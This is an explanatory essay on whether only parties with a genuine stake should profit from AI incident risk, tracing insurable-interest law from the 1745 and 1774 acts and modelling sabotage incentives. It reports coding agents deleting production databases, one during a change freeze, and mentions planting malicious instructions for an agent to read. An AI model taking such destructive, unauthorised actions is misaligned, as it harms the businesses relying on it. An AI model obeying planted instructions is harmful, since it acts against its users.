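# Should only parties with a genuine stake be allowed to profit from AI incident risk?

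## Who is paid when an AI system fails

In Britain and the United States, a person may insure a house, a ship or a life only if its loss would leave that person worse off, a connection lawyers call insurable interest. Parliament made it a condition of marine insurance in 1745 and of life insurance in 1774, when people were using policies to bet on ships and on the lives of strangers. Most other financial contracts have no such condition. An investor can bet against the shares of a company they have nothing to do with, and traders on a prediction market can buy and sell contracts on whether an event will happen without having any connection to it.

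An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or fails in a way that could have caused it. Insurers sell some cover against AI failures, several authors have proposed bonds that would pay out after an AI disaster, and forecasting sites run markets on whether one will occur. A stake requirement would extend a rule from insurance to all of these contracts, so that only someone who would lose from an AI incident could hold a contract that pays when it happens.

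### The wiped database

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a customer's computer systems with little supervision. One customer, a mid-sized business, gives the agent access to its records. During a routine job, the agent deletes them all, and the business loses $1 million in repairs and missed sales.

Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's live database and its backups with one command to the company's cloud provider. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though the data was eventually recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database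 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the event as an AI incident because it harmed the company and those who relied on its service. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Three suppliers had a part in the PocketOS deletion (the maker of the agent, the maker of the model and the cloud provider), but the example combines them into a single developer.

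### Who collects if the agent wipes the data

If the customer has insurance that covers damage to its data, its insurer pays towards the $1 million. If the customer sues and the developer has liability insurance, the developer's insurer pays what the developer owes. Either company may not have such cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by the think tank CSIS, reports that most people in the insurance industry believe current general business policies cover AI losses, but that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies. CSIS also notes that AI vendors cap their liability, which leaves the customer with much of a loss like this one.

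A trader may hold an event contract, which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. In the example, a contract might pay $1 if the developer's agent destroys a customer's data before the end of the year. Manifold's play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* shows the kind of wording such a contract needs. Its terms count each death as $10 million of damage and require that the incident would not have happened without the AI.

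The short seller has no contract tied to the deletion. Short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. If news of the wiped records drives down the developer's share price, the short seller keeps the difference. If the price doesn't fall, the short seller gains nothing, however bad the damage was.

Two more people may get money for what they know. A bounty hunter is an outside researcher who finds the flaw that lets the agent delete records and reports it to the developer for a fee, ideally before any customer has lost anything. A whistleblower is typically an employee who tells a regulator that the developer knew of the flaw and kept selling the agent. Some schemes give the whistleblower a share of the penalty.

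Of these six, only the customer and the developer are sure to be worse off when the records vanish. The others usually lose nothing, but someone in one of those roles can still have a stake. The customer might buy event contracts because it cannot find insurance, and a fund with a large holding in the developer might sell some shares short to offset it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a hedge from a bet. Semafor's *When does a hedge become a bet?* recalls a 2019 dispute over the hedge fund Bridgewater's purchase of $1.5 billion of options that would pay if share prices fell. Bridgewater's founder, Ray Dalio, insisted that the options protected the firm's other investments, but those investments were secret, so few people could judge.

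### Who collects if nothing happens

When insurance, a catastrophe bond or an event contract pays out on a failure, the money comes from a party that does better if no failure occurs. If there is no failure, the insurer keeps the premium without paying a claim. Investors in a catastrophe bond, who lose their money to the sponsor if a defined disaster occurs, get that money back with interest. The trader on the other side of an event contract keeps what the first trader paid for it.

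The protection buyer collects if the event happens, and the protection seller keeps the premium if it does not. The buyer of a financial instrument can be the protection seller, as when someone buys a catastrophe bond. On a prediction market, the roles depend on how the statement is worded. A trader who buys "yes" on "the agent will get through the year without destroying any data" is a protection seller, because that trader loses if the agent fails.

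### Interest, indemnity and moral hazard

The *Summary of Responses to Issues Paper 10* (2016), from Britain's official law reformers, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, gives a simple definition of a stake: the person taking out the insurance must stand to benefit if the insured thing is preserved, or to suffer if it is lost or damaged. The customer has a stake in its records, and the developer has one in its own liability. A rival developer has no stake in either, and may well gain business from the deletion.

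Insurable interest determines who may hold a policy. Indemnity is a separate principle that limits the payout to the loss suffered. A customer that loses $1 million cannot collect $3 million, so it has nothing to gain by arranging the loss. Some scholars think this is enough protection. John Birds, an insurance law professor, told the two commissions that requiring an insurable interest is unnecessary because indemnity already stops anyone from recovering more than they are due. Most respondents to the consultation wanted to keep the requirement.

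Birds was writing about policies that pay according to a measured loss. Most life insurance pays a fixed sum instead, and so does an event contract. A trader with 200,000 of the $1 contracts described above collects $200,000 regardless of how much, if anything, the deletion cost that trader. Where no one measures the loss, indemnity cannot limit the payout, so a stake requirement would have to be the only safeguard.

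Moral hazard is a change in people's behaviour because they are protected against a loss or stand to receive money for it. The term has a narrow and a wide sense. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission use it for the incentive to bring about the insured event on purpose. Loshin (2007) points out in *Insurance Law's Hapless Busybody* that people often use it for the milder tendency of policyholders to take less care of insured property. These two problems need different remedies, and much confusion about what a stake requirement can do comes from failing to distinguish them.

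### The rule binds one side only

The protection buyer must have an insurable interest, but the insurer needs no connection with the customer's records and has none before it sells the policy.

*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2012) uses the example of a worker who insures her income to show why this must usually be so. The same example works for the customer if the sums are a hundred times larger. Suppose the customer's records are worth $1 million and, for easy arithmetic, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of wiping them this year. The customer agrees to pay $100,000 if the records survive the year and to receive $900,000 if the agent wipes them. Either way, the customer ends up with $900,000. The insurer expects to take in 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000 and to pay out 0.1 × $900,000 = $90,000, so the price is fair before costs and profit.

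The customer has passed its risk to the insurer, which had none before and now has a nine-in-ten chance of gaining $100,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $900,000. A single policy like this is a bet, and it becomes a business only because the insurer sells many of them on largely unrelated risks, which keeps its total payouts fairly steady from year to year.

This pooling is harder with AI because one model may serve many businesses and, as CSIS warns, a single failure could set off thousands of claims at once. People are therefore looking for sellers of cover outside the insurance industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes catastrophe bonds as a way to reach much more capital than insurers have. Banham (2026) gathers early reactions to the idea that prediction markets could supply reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy. In either case, the people who put up the money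 would be useful because they have no stake in the customer's records.

A Spanish football club's insurance shows how risk can pass from a party with a stake to traders who need none. Osasuna would lose income from tickets, concessions and broadcasting if it dropped to a lower league, so it bought $7 million of cover against relegation through the broker Howden. Semafor reported that the risk ended up on Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts. The club replied that it had signed a standard insurance contract, had placed no bet and knew nothing of what others did afterwards. Osasuna had an obvious stake, and so did whoever insured it, who could use Kalshi to pass the risk on. The traders who took on that risk needed no connection to the club. Kalshi would also let a stranger buy protection against Osasuna's relegation, and the old insurance rule would exclude only that stranger.

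In some markets, the sellers of protection also have a stake. A farmer who fears a low wheat price can trade with a baker who fears a high one, and both reduce their risk. Few such pairs exist for AI failures. A data-recovery firm earns more in a year when agents delete a lot of data, so it could afford to pay out then, but such firms could hardly cover every business that runs an agent. A rule requiring both sides to have a stake would leave most customers with nobody to buy protection from.

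### Three different worries

Someone might cause an incident in order to collect on it. The trader with $200,000 riding on a deletion could plant a malicious instruction in a document that the agent will read. An engineer at the developer could cause the deletion more easily. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court described this danger in 1911, when he wrote that a life insurance policy gives a holder with no interest in the insured person's life "a sinister counter interest" in that person's death. According to Loshin, Parliament's chief target was gambling, although the first act also mentioned ships "fraudulently lost", and American courts later made deliberate loss the main reason for the rule. Of the worries that matter for AI, this is the one that lawmakers and judges designed a stake requirement to address.

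Requiring a genuine stake does not prevent the carelessness that insurance can encourage, known as moral hazard. A customer with generous cover may not bother to keep a second backup somewhere the agent cannot reach, and a developer with liability insurance may ship the agent without a step that asks for confirmation before it deletes anything. Both would easily pass the test. Insurers usually limit carelessness through measures such as leaving part of the loss with the policyholder or insisting on precautions. These measures are weak so far for AI because, as CSIS finds, insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls they claim are in place. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers can still often reduce harm despite moral hazard, particularly where the insured already had too little reason to take care.

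A developer may also conceal an incident by settling quietly with the customer to protect its reputation, and the customer may prefer that nobody hears of it. Financial bets on the incident add to the pressure on what gets recorded. Protection sellers do better if the deletion is never recorded, while protection buyers want it recorded whether or not it happened. Much then depends on the settlement source, which is the person, database or body whose statement decides whether a contract pays. *Betting on risk changes the world* (Harford, 2026) describes how bets on the prediction market Polymarket were decided by a report of an Iranian missile strike near Jerusalem, written by Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel. People offered Fabian bribes to change the report, and then made death threats.

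A stake requirement does little about concealment and could increase it. Most bounty hunters and whistleblowers who expose failures have lost nothing from them, so a rule that let only injured parties profit would remove their reward. Even the trader with the event contract is a harder case than it seems, because the same position creates an incentive both to cause a deletion and to publicise one that the developer would rather hide.

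### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proposal for a stake requirement specific to AI incidents. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) revives the insurable-interest doctrine as a model for prediction markets, including contracts on website outages, but it proposes keeping dangerous contracts off the exchanges altogether instead of testing each buyer for a stake. Semafor found no equivalent of the doctrine in Kalshi's rulebook or in the regulations of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American agency that supervises Kalshi.

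Proposals about AI risk, by contrast, tend to invite outsiders to take part. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) names hedge funds among the natural investors in AI catastrophe bonds, and suggests that they could earn interest on the bonds while betting against technology shares. Such an investor would be selling protection through the bond but would gain if the shares crashed. If the bet against the shares were the larger position, the investor would profit overall from a disaster that wiped out the bond, and nobody who looked only at the bond would know.

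## The British acts of 1745 and 1774 and what counts as a stake

Until 1745, anyone in England could insure a ship in which they had no stake by adding a few words to the policy. Courts otherwise treated a policy as a promise to compensate for a loss, as Atmeh (2011) explains in *Regulation Not Prohibition*, so a policyholder who could not prove a loss got nothing. If the policy included the words "interest or no interest", the insurer promised to pay whether or not the policyholder had lost anything. In other policies, the parties agreed that the policy itself was sufficient proof of interest. Lawyers still call these "policy proof of interest" or PPI policies.

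The Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2015) reports that English courts were reluctant to override such clauses, and that by the mid-eighteenth century people commonly used marine and life insurance to gamble. A wager policy is one whose holder has no interest in the thing insured.

### Why Parliament blamed the policies for lost ships

The same clauses helped dishonest owners. Suppose an owner insured a £2,000 ship for £5,000. Because the insurer had agreed not to ask for proof of loss, the owner would gain £3,000 if the ship sank, and could make that more likely by overloading it or sending it out in bad repair.

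Parliament complained of this in the preamble to the Marine Insurance Act 1745, which Alexander (1912) reprints in *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland*. Parliament claimed that, because of these policies, "great numbers of ships" and their cargoes had been "fraudulently lost and destroyed" or captured in wartime. It also blamed the policies for smuggling, since they protected smugglers from loss and helped to conceal the trade, and lastly for gambling.

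The 1745 act voided four kinds of policy: those made "interest or no interest", those with no proof of interest beyond the policy itself, those made by way of gaming or wagering, and those that denied the insurer any right to what could be salvaged. It applied only to ships belonging to the king or his subjects and to the goods on board them.

The 1745 act also banned most reinsurance of marine risks, even though an insurer that has covered a ship loses money if the ship sinks and so has a stake. It allowed reinsurance only if the insurer had become insolvent or bankrupt or had died, and the new policy had to state that it was reinsurance. The Marine Insurance Act 1906, which replaced the 1745 act, lists reinsurance among the legitimate interests. If the ban still stood and applied to AI, insurers could not pass on the risk of many claims from one faulty model.

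### Bets on lives and the act of 1774

The 1745 act did not cover life insurance, and for almost thirty years people kept insuring the lives of strangers. According to the Law Commission, they took out policies on George II and on Sir Robert Walpole, the former prime minister. Newspapers printed the odds that public figures would survive, and many people believed that reading their own odds hastened the deaths of those named. Atmeh adds that gamblers bought policies on defendants in capital trials, in effect betting on whether they would hang.

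Parliament responded with the *Life Assurance Act 1774*. Section 1 voids any insurance on a life, or on "any other event or events whatsoever", if the person who would benefit has no interest in that life or event. The words about other events seem broad enough to cover a policy that pays a fixed sum if an AI agent deletes a company's records. But in 1994 the Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from overseas, held that the act does not apply to indemnity insurance, which pays only for the loss suffered. The act also governs only insurance, and lawmakers later separated derivatives from insurance.

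Section 2 requires the policy to name the person who has the interest or for whose benefit it is made. That would help outsiders tell a hedge from a bet, since they could at least start asking what else the holder owns. But the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Reforming insurance contract law* (2018) calls the penalty for omitting the name unfair, because an insurer that leaves it out can then refuse to pay.

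Section 3 of the 1774 act caps the payout at the value of the interest. In *Hebden v West* (1863), a clerk had insured his employer's life for £5,000 with one company and £2,500 with another. The clerk had seven years of guaranteed employment at £600 a year, worth £4,200 in total. He also owed the employer £4,700, which the employer had promised not to call in during his own lifetime. The court counted the job but ignored the promise because it was not legally binding. The first insurer had already paid £5,000, more than the job was worth, so the second owed nothing. A similar cap could limit payouts on event contracts, much as indemnity limits payouts on ordinary policies to the loss suffered.

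Section 4 leaves out insurance on "ships, goods, or merchandises".

The preamble to the 1774 act gives one reason for it, "a mischievous kind of gaming", and does not mention murder. Even Justice Holmes, in the 1911 opinion on the "sinister counter interest", acknowledged that the early English objection to these policies was that they were gambling. That objection also applies to a stranger's bet on an AI failure, even if the stranger could never cause one. But if the worry is sabotage, an engineer with access to the system is a greater concern than that stranger, whether or not the engineer has a stake.

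### A legal right or a likely loss

Neither act defined "interest", so judges had to. The leading case, *Lucena v Craufurd*, reached the House of Lords in 1806. The Royal Navy had seized Dutch ships and taken them to St Helena before Britain declared war on the Dutch. Commissioners appointed by the king, who were to manage the ships once they reached Britain, insured them for the voyage, and some were lost on the way. The Lords had to decide whether the commissioners had an interest in ships that had not yet come under their control.

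The judges who advised the Lords disagreed. One thought the commissioners' interest was sufficient. Another said they had only "a naked expectation" of managing the ships, according to the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 June 1806 vol 7 c833*). If that were enough, the judge said, they could have insured every Dutch ship still in a Dutch port, in case the navy brought it in.

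Lord Eldon, who gave the leading opinion, held that an interest must be "a right in the property", or a right arising from a contract about it. An expectation was not enough, however likely it was to come true. If it were, he argued, the dock company could insure the ship, and so could the dock master, the warehouse-keeper, the porter and everyone else who expected to earn something when it arrived.

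Mr Justice Lawrence, one of the advising judges, proposed a wider test, under which a person had an interest in a thing if they would have "benefit from its existence, prejudice from its destruction". The Law Commission explains that Lawrence required the benefit or loss to follow in the ordinary and probable course of things, and that a person whose profit could easily disappear for other reasons would fail the test, because nobody could show that the insured event had caused the loss.

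This distinction decided *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925). Mr Macaura was the only shareholder in a company and its main creditor, and he insured the company's timber in his own name. When the timber burned, almost all of the loss fell on him. The House of Lords rejected his claim because the timber belonged to the company and he had no legal right in it, although Lawrence's test would have let him collect.

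Another shareholder succeeded with a more carefully worded policy. In *Wilson v Jones*, in the 1860s, he had insured a telegraph cable that a company was laying, and a handwritten clause extended the policy to every risk of laying it successfully. The court held that he had insured his own interest in the project's success, which he was entitled to do.

English judges have generally looked for ways to uphold a policy. In *Stock v Inglis* (1884), the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, said that courts should lean in favour of finding an interest, because an insurer that denies one after taking the premium is often relying on a mere technicality. The Law Commission concludes that courts have moved towards Lawrence's test, which the Supreme Court of Canada adopted in 1987, but i-law's *Marine Insurance*, a legal textbook, describes the two approaches as still competing. The rules for life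 insurance are stricter. Outside a few family relationships, British law requires a financial interest that the law recognises, whereas American law accepts a reasonable expectation of loss.

### Keeping or selling a policy after the stake has gone

The rules for insuring lives and ships differ on when a person must have a stake. Since *Dalby v India and London Life* (1854), the holder of a life policy has needed an interest only when taking it out, so the policy can still pay after that interest has ended. Under section 6 of the 1906 act, a person who insures a ship must have an interest when the loss occurs, but need not have had one when the policy started.

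Suppose the customer buys protection against the agent in January and stops using the agent in June, and the agent wipes another company's records in September. If the protection pays on any deletion by the agent and the life rule applies, the customer collects. Since June it has stood to profit from an incident without being harmed by one, and it may still know something about how the agent can go wrong. Under the ship rule it gets nothing. The ship rule is therefore better for removing the incentive to cause an incident, although it requires someone to check whether the holder still has a stake at the time of the loss.

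A holder can also sell the policy. In *Warnock v Davis* (1881), the US Supreme Court held that transferring a life policy to someone with no insurable interest was as objectionable as letting that person take one out, since the buyer would be "directly interested in the early death of the assured". Thirty years later, in *Grigsby v Russell*, the court allowed such a transfer. Permitting sales can help policyholders who can no longer afford the premiums, because an investor may pay them much more than the insurer would to cancel the policy.

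Once people could sell policies to strangers, investors could get round the rule. In stranger-originated life insurance, a person insures their own life, in which they have an interest, but an investor pays the premiums and then takes over the policy, typically as soon as the period in which the insurer can challenge it has ended. In *Kramer v Phoenix Life* (2010), New York's highest court allowed the person to transfer the policy immediately. In 2011 a Delaware court let insurers dispute the original interest even after the challenge period had ended.

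A hedge fund could do the same with AI incidents by paying a customer to buy protection and then transfer it to the fund. A stake requirement that applied only to the first buyer would not stop this, but applying it to every later buyer would make the protection harder to sell.

Atmeh thinks the American experience is a reason to abolish the insurable interest doctrine, which Loshin also criticises on economic grounds. Sophisticated investors get around it, but the legal fees reduce what the original policyholder receives. Insurers can ignore a doubtful interest while they collect premiums and challenge it only when a claim arrives. Atmeh argues that laws against murder and fraud already deal with the real danger, since they stop a killer from collecting. That is less reassuring for AI incidents, where it may be hard to tell a planted instruction from an ordinary malfunction.

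### The act that singled out a shipowner's employees

More than 160 years after the 1745 act, people were still betting on shipwrecks. In April 1909, Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for trade, told the House of Commons that PPI policies were void in law but "not void in fact", because insurers valued their reputations and always paid (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 April 1909 vol 3 cc1676-81*, 1909).

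Official inquiries into lost ships had found people speculating on the losses. A solicitor in Ireland held £6,000 of speculative policies on the *Firth of Forth*, whose master was the solicitor's cousin. Speculators had £12,000 on the *Albion*, including £3,200 held by a clerk in Cardiff. A Cardiff dock worker with £2,000 on the same ship admitted to once before "spotting the winner". A retired shipmaster had put £1,000 on the loss of the *Oxus*, after betting on four earlier ships and making money on two. The shipmaster credited good judgment, but the court was not convinced. People in the trade had apparently marked the *Oxus* as a "spotted ship", one likely to sink, and people on board had said during its last voyage that it would be lost.

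These inquiries did not prove that any of the speculators sank a ship. In the *Firth of Forth* case, the court could not establish what caused the damage. Someone who bets that a badly maintained ship will be lost may simply know about its condition. Churchill still thought the betting did harm, because it raised premiums for the owners of "spotted ships", spread suspicion about their masters and added to the danger for crews.

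The resulting *Marine Insurance (Gambling Policies) Act 1909* made it a crime to take out marine insurance without a genuine interest in the safety of the ship or cargo, or a genuine expectation of acquiring one. Offenders faced a fine or up to six months in prison and forfeited any payout. Brokers and insurers who knowingly took part were also guilty. Churchill did not ban PPI policies outright, because honest traders used them when a real interest was hard to prove. If a cargo of grain rose in value while at sea, for example, a PPI policy was the easiest way to insure the increase.

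Under section 1(1)(b), a shipowner's employee who was not a part owner of the ship committed an offence simply by insuring it on PPI terms. Anyone else accused of gambling had to have a chance to explain before a prosecution began, and could escape conviction by proving a genuine interest, but employees had neither protection. A sailor with wages at risk had a real stake in the ship's safe return, and the 1906 act recognises wages as an insurable interest, but the sailor had to insure them under a policy that required proof of interest.

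This clause is the closest historical precedent for a rule about staff at AI companies. It is an early control test, a rule that bars people from betting on an event they can cause or influence, whether or not they would lose from it. The developer's engineer is in a similar position to the sailor. The engineer may lose a job if the agent destroys a customer's data, and may own shares in the developer, so a simple stake requirement could let the engineer bet on a deletion. A rule modelled on the 1909 act would bar that bet. The act's exception for part owners would probably not cover the engineer, since *Macaura* shows that owning shares in a company is different from owning its property.

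The Law Commission found no evidence that anyone was ever prosecuted under the act, which could mean that it deterred speculators or that nobody enforced it. The *Marine Insurance* textbook describes PPI clauses as still in use. Parties used to pin the clause to the policy so that they could remove it before going to court, and one judge complained of having only two pinholes as evidence. Making a contract unenforceable does little when both sides intend to honour it. It would do even less on a prediction market that holds traders' money in advance and pays the winners automatically.

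### What survives of the rule

Britain's stake requirement now depends on the type of insurance. The 1774 act still governs life insurance, and the 1906 act still governs marine insurance. For most other insurance in England, the requirement came indirectly from the Gaming Act 1845, which made wagers unenforceable. The Gambling Act 2005 repealed that provision from September 2007, and Parliament did not discuss how the repeal would affect insurance.

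Atmeh says England abolished the doctrine for property "by accident". However, several consultees told the Law Commission that the 2005 act was never meant to affect insurance, and the Commission concludes that judge-made law probably still requires an interest, although the point is uncertain in England and Wales. Whether it does may make little difference to a customer with an ordinary policy on its data, because the indemnity principle would still apply.

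The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published a revised draft bill in June 2018. It would let people insure another person's life if they had a "reasonable prospect" of suffering economic loss from the death, which is much closer to Lawrence's test than to Eldon's. It would also remove the 1774 act's cap on payouts for life insurance and repeal the 1909 act. A contract without an interest would be void but no longer illegal. The commissions refused to give adults an automatic interest in the lives of their parents and grandparents, because of the danger to vulnerable older people, so an adult who wanted to insure a parent would have to meet the economic loss test.

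The commissions dropped their plans for other kinds of insurance, including the kinds most relevant to AI, because few people had asked for reform. They have not published a final report. In August 2026, the Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* project page still listed the responses as under analysis. The Scottish Law Commission's *Insurance law* page attributes the delay to competing priorities and leaves open whether the work will continue.

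Australia has gone further. Its Insurance Contracts Act 1984 let policyholders claim for economic loss without having a legal right in the insured property, and a later reform ended the insurable interest requirement for life insurance. Atmeh points out that the Australian insurance market kept growing. That is good evidence that insurers can manage without the requirement, but weak evidence about crime, because a market can grow while a few policyholders commit fraud or more serious crimes. Australian property insurance also still pays for losses, so the country has not tested what happens when strangers can collect fixed sums on other people's disasters.

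### Who would have a stake in an AI failure

The two tests from *Lucena v Craufurd* give different answers for several of the people affected when an AI agent deletes a customer's records. In the table, the injured third party is one of the customer's clients, whose paid booking disappears with the records.

| Party | Eldon: a right in the records, or under a contract about them | Lawrence: a probable loss if they are deleted |
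|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Only for what it may owe under its contract | Yes, including probable lost sales |
| Injured third party | Usually no | Yes, if the loss follows in the ordinary course of events |
| Rival developer | No | Usually no, and it may gain |
| Member of the public | No | No for one company's records, perhaps yes for a disaster |

The customer's stake is easy to establish. Even if a court hesitated to treat data as property, the customer would normally have a contract with the company that stores it.

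The developer can insure its own liability under either test, but the size of its stake depends on the test. If its contract limits what it owes the customer to $50,000, then that is its entire interest in the customer's records under Eldon's test. Lawrence's test might add the sales it would probably lose when the news got out, which could be worth far more. A court would then have to estimate those sales, and the developer would have a strong incentive to give a high figure.

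A developer with thousands of customers might prefer a policy that pays a fixed sum for each deletion. *Feasey v Sun Life* (2003) offers some support for allowing such a policy. Steamship Mutual, which insured shipowners against claims by people injured on board, had bought cover that paid it a fixed sum for every death or disablement. The Court of Appeal accepted that Steamship had an interest in those lives because the injuries would lead to claims it had to pay. One judge dissented, arguing that only Parliament or the House of Lords could relax Eldon's test.

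Several suppliers may also share a stake. English courts let subcontractors insure a whole building project together with the owner, since damage to any part could leave them without work. The maker of an AI agent, the maker of its underlying model and the cloud provider might make a similar argument for a joint policy on the system they run together. The building cases suggest a limit, because a subcontractor loses that shared stake once its work is finished.

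Timing is a problem for the injured third party, because the client may not know before the deletion that the business uses an AI agent. If a rule tested for a stake at the time of purchase, the client would have to foresee the connection. A test at the time of the loss would be easier to satisfy, but the client would still need to have bought protection beforehand.

The rival would normally fail both tests. But if its own agent runs on the same model, a serious failure could drive away its customers too, so it might claim a stake in the developer's safety. A court applying Lawrence's test would then have to decide whether the failure or ordinary competition more likely caused any fall in the rival's sales.

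Whether members of the public have a stake depends on the size of the incident. A stranger has no stake in one company's records. But almost everyone would lose from an AI failure that shut down a national payment system, so almost everyone could pass Lawrence's test for a contract on that event. Eldon's test would exclude most of them, including many who would suffer real losses. A stake requirement based on likely loss therefore excludes the most people when incidents are small and hardly anyone when they are largest, unless it also limits how much each person can collect.

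## How a stake changes the incentive to cause a loss

A person who would lose $100 if an AI agent deleted a company's records has a stake in those records, but that stake will hardly deter sabotage if the person also holds contracts that pay $1 million on a deletion. The stake needed to deter sabotage rises with the payout, and it also depends on the cost of the sabotage and the risk of detection.

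### The saboteur's sum

Call the payout P and the holder's own loss from the event L. Causing the event costs the holder c. There is a chance q that the authorities catch the holder, who then forfeits the payout and pays a penalty F. On average, the holder's gain from causing the event is:

(1 − q)P − L − c − qF

The holder bears L and c whether or not they are detected, collects P only if they are not, and pays F only if they are. The formula leaves out the price of the contract because the holder has already paid it when deciding whether to cause the event. Someone who plans the scheme before buying the contract would subtract the price. The formula also assumes that the event would not have happened anyway.

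If P is no larger than L, the gain can never be positive. Even a holder with no fear of detection would lose at least as much through L as they received through P, and would also bear c, however small. A rule that requires only some stake does not guarantee that P stays within L, since the person with $100 at risk would satisfy it. The law also has to cap the payout at the loss.

Home insurance in most American states has both, as Molk explains in *Playing with Fire*. Event contracts have neither.

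Suppose a trader buys one million of the $1 event contracts on a deletion at 5 cents each, for $50,000 in total. Causing a deletion would cost the trader $100,000, the chance of detection is 30%, and the penalty if detected is $1 million. The table compares this trader with a customer who holds the same contracts but would lose $1 million from the deletion, and with a trader whom the exchange limits to $25,000 of contracts.

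| Holder | Expected payout, (1 − q)P | Own loss, L | Cost, c | Expected penalty, qF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader with no stake | $700,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Customer with a full stake | $700,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$700,000 |
| Trader with no stake, payout capped at $25,000 | $17,500 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$382,500 |

The first trader still makes $250,000 after paying for the contracts. To remove that trader's incentive at the time of the sabotage, the authorities would have to raise the chance of detection to 45%. A stake of $300,000 would also remove it, even though the stake is much smaller than the payout, because the cost and the expected penalty offset the rest of the payout.

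Few people seem to have tried this in the stock market. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that anyone could bet against a company's shares and then burn down its factory, yet lists only a handful of attempts. It concludes that people try it only when they can trade with their own money, do the damage themselves and feel safe from detection. Typical prediction markets also have much less money at stake than stock markets. The post recommends ensuring that investigators can subpoena trading records, which would raise q.

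This is reassuring, but the list would not include a saboteur whom nobody suspected. The attackers on it who came closest to succeeding used digital methods. They sold a company's shares, then hit it with ransomware or stole its data. Someone who plants an instruction for an AI agent can also work from a distance, and investigators may mistake the result for an ordinary malfunction. Both c and q could therefore be lower than for burning down a factory.

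### Limiting the payout instead

An exchange can set a position limit, a cap on how many contracts one trader may hold. As the last row of the table shows, this can deter even a trader who has no stake. In the example, any payout below about $571,000 would be too small to justify the sabotage. The exchange also only has to count contracts, so it doesn't need to investigate each trader's losses. Macey and Enriques want a presumption against listing contracts that reward sabotage, but would let an exchange overcome it with safeguards such as position limits or a ban on certain participants.

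Forty accomplices with $25,000 each could still hold $1 million, so the exchange has to know who its traders are and whether they are working together. A low limit also hurts the customer, who could cover only one-fortieth of its $1 million loss. The exchange could let holders exceed the limit if they prove a larger loss. It would then need to examine stakes only for large positions, although holders of those positions have the most to gain from exaggerating their losses.

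Limits are less effective against insiders. An engineer with access to the agent might be able to cause a deletion for $1,000 and believe the chance of detection is 1%. With the same $1 million penalty, the engineer would expect to gain $13,750 from a $25,000 payout. Requiring a stake would not help much either unless the stake nearly matched the payout. If the engineer held $1 million of contracts, only a personal loss of at least $979,000 would remove the incentive. This case is better suited to a control test like the one in the 1909 act, which stopped a shipowner's employees from buying certain policies whatever their stake.

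### Holders who pass the test and still gain

The guarantee that a holder cannot profit depends on measuring L correctly, and holders have good reason to overstate it. Suppose a deletion would cost a developer $200,000 in lost sales, but the developer claims it would lose $1 million and buys that much protection. Given the costs and risks in the example, it would gain $100,000 by causing the deletion.

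A holder may also care less about the loss than its accounts suggest. Loshin gives the example of an owner who never liked the insured property. A company that was about to scrap an old database might welcome a payout for the cost of rebuilding it. Molk notes that home insurance often pays to replace an old house with a new one, which can leave the owner better off.

Other investments can cancel a stake. A fund might own shares in the developer that would fall by $1 million after a deletion. It passes the test and buys $1 million of event contracts, but it also holds options that would gain $1 million from the same fall in the share price. If the fund could keep the profit on the options even after detection, its gain from causing the deletion would be $300,000, the same as for a trader with no stake.

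L therefore has to be the holder's net stake, meaning everything the holder would lose from the event minus everything it would gain from it apart from the contract in question. *Insurable Interest and the Law* (Arnold-Dwyer, Davey and O'Neill, 2020), a presentation by insurance law specialists, mentions the "empty creditor", a lender with so much protection against a borrower's default that it no longer minds if the borrower defaults. The cap likewise has to apply to all of the holder's contracts combined. Otherwise, a customer that would lose $1 million could hold $1 million of protection with each of three sellers, and would gain $700,000 by causing the deletion even though no single contract exceeded its loss.

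L may be negative for a rival developer. If the rival would earn and keep $500,000 in profit from customers who abandoned the faulty agent, it would gain $100,000 from causing the deletion, even without holding any contract. A stake requirement could stop the rival from also holding $1 million of contracts, but it cannot remove the original incentive.

The formula also assumes that the person who collects P is the one who suffers L. A stranger could pay a customer to buy the contracts and hand over any winnings, then bribe an engineer to cause the deletion. Both would pass a check that looked at them separately, because the customer has a stake and the engineer has no contract. Macey and Enriques cite a criminal case that alleges a similar scheme in baseball, in which pitchers rigged pitches so that others could win bets.

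Bribery can also make causing a loss profitable for a holder with a real but inadequate stake. At the costs in the example, a customer with $1 million of contracts and a true loss of $400,000 would lose $100,000 by causing the deletion on its own. If a $50,000 bribe gets an engineer to do it and lowers the chance of detection to 10%, the customer gains $350,000. But the engineer is then a witness, and could raise the chance of detection again by talking.

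Some culprits care little about money. A former employee with a grudge might delete the records without being paid, and neither a stake requirement nor a position limit would remove that motive. A payout could still help such a person finance the attack. Loshin adds that a stake can help conceal a crime, because a recent policy on a murdered relative is easier to explain than one on a murdered stranger. A stake would then lower q in the formula.

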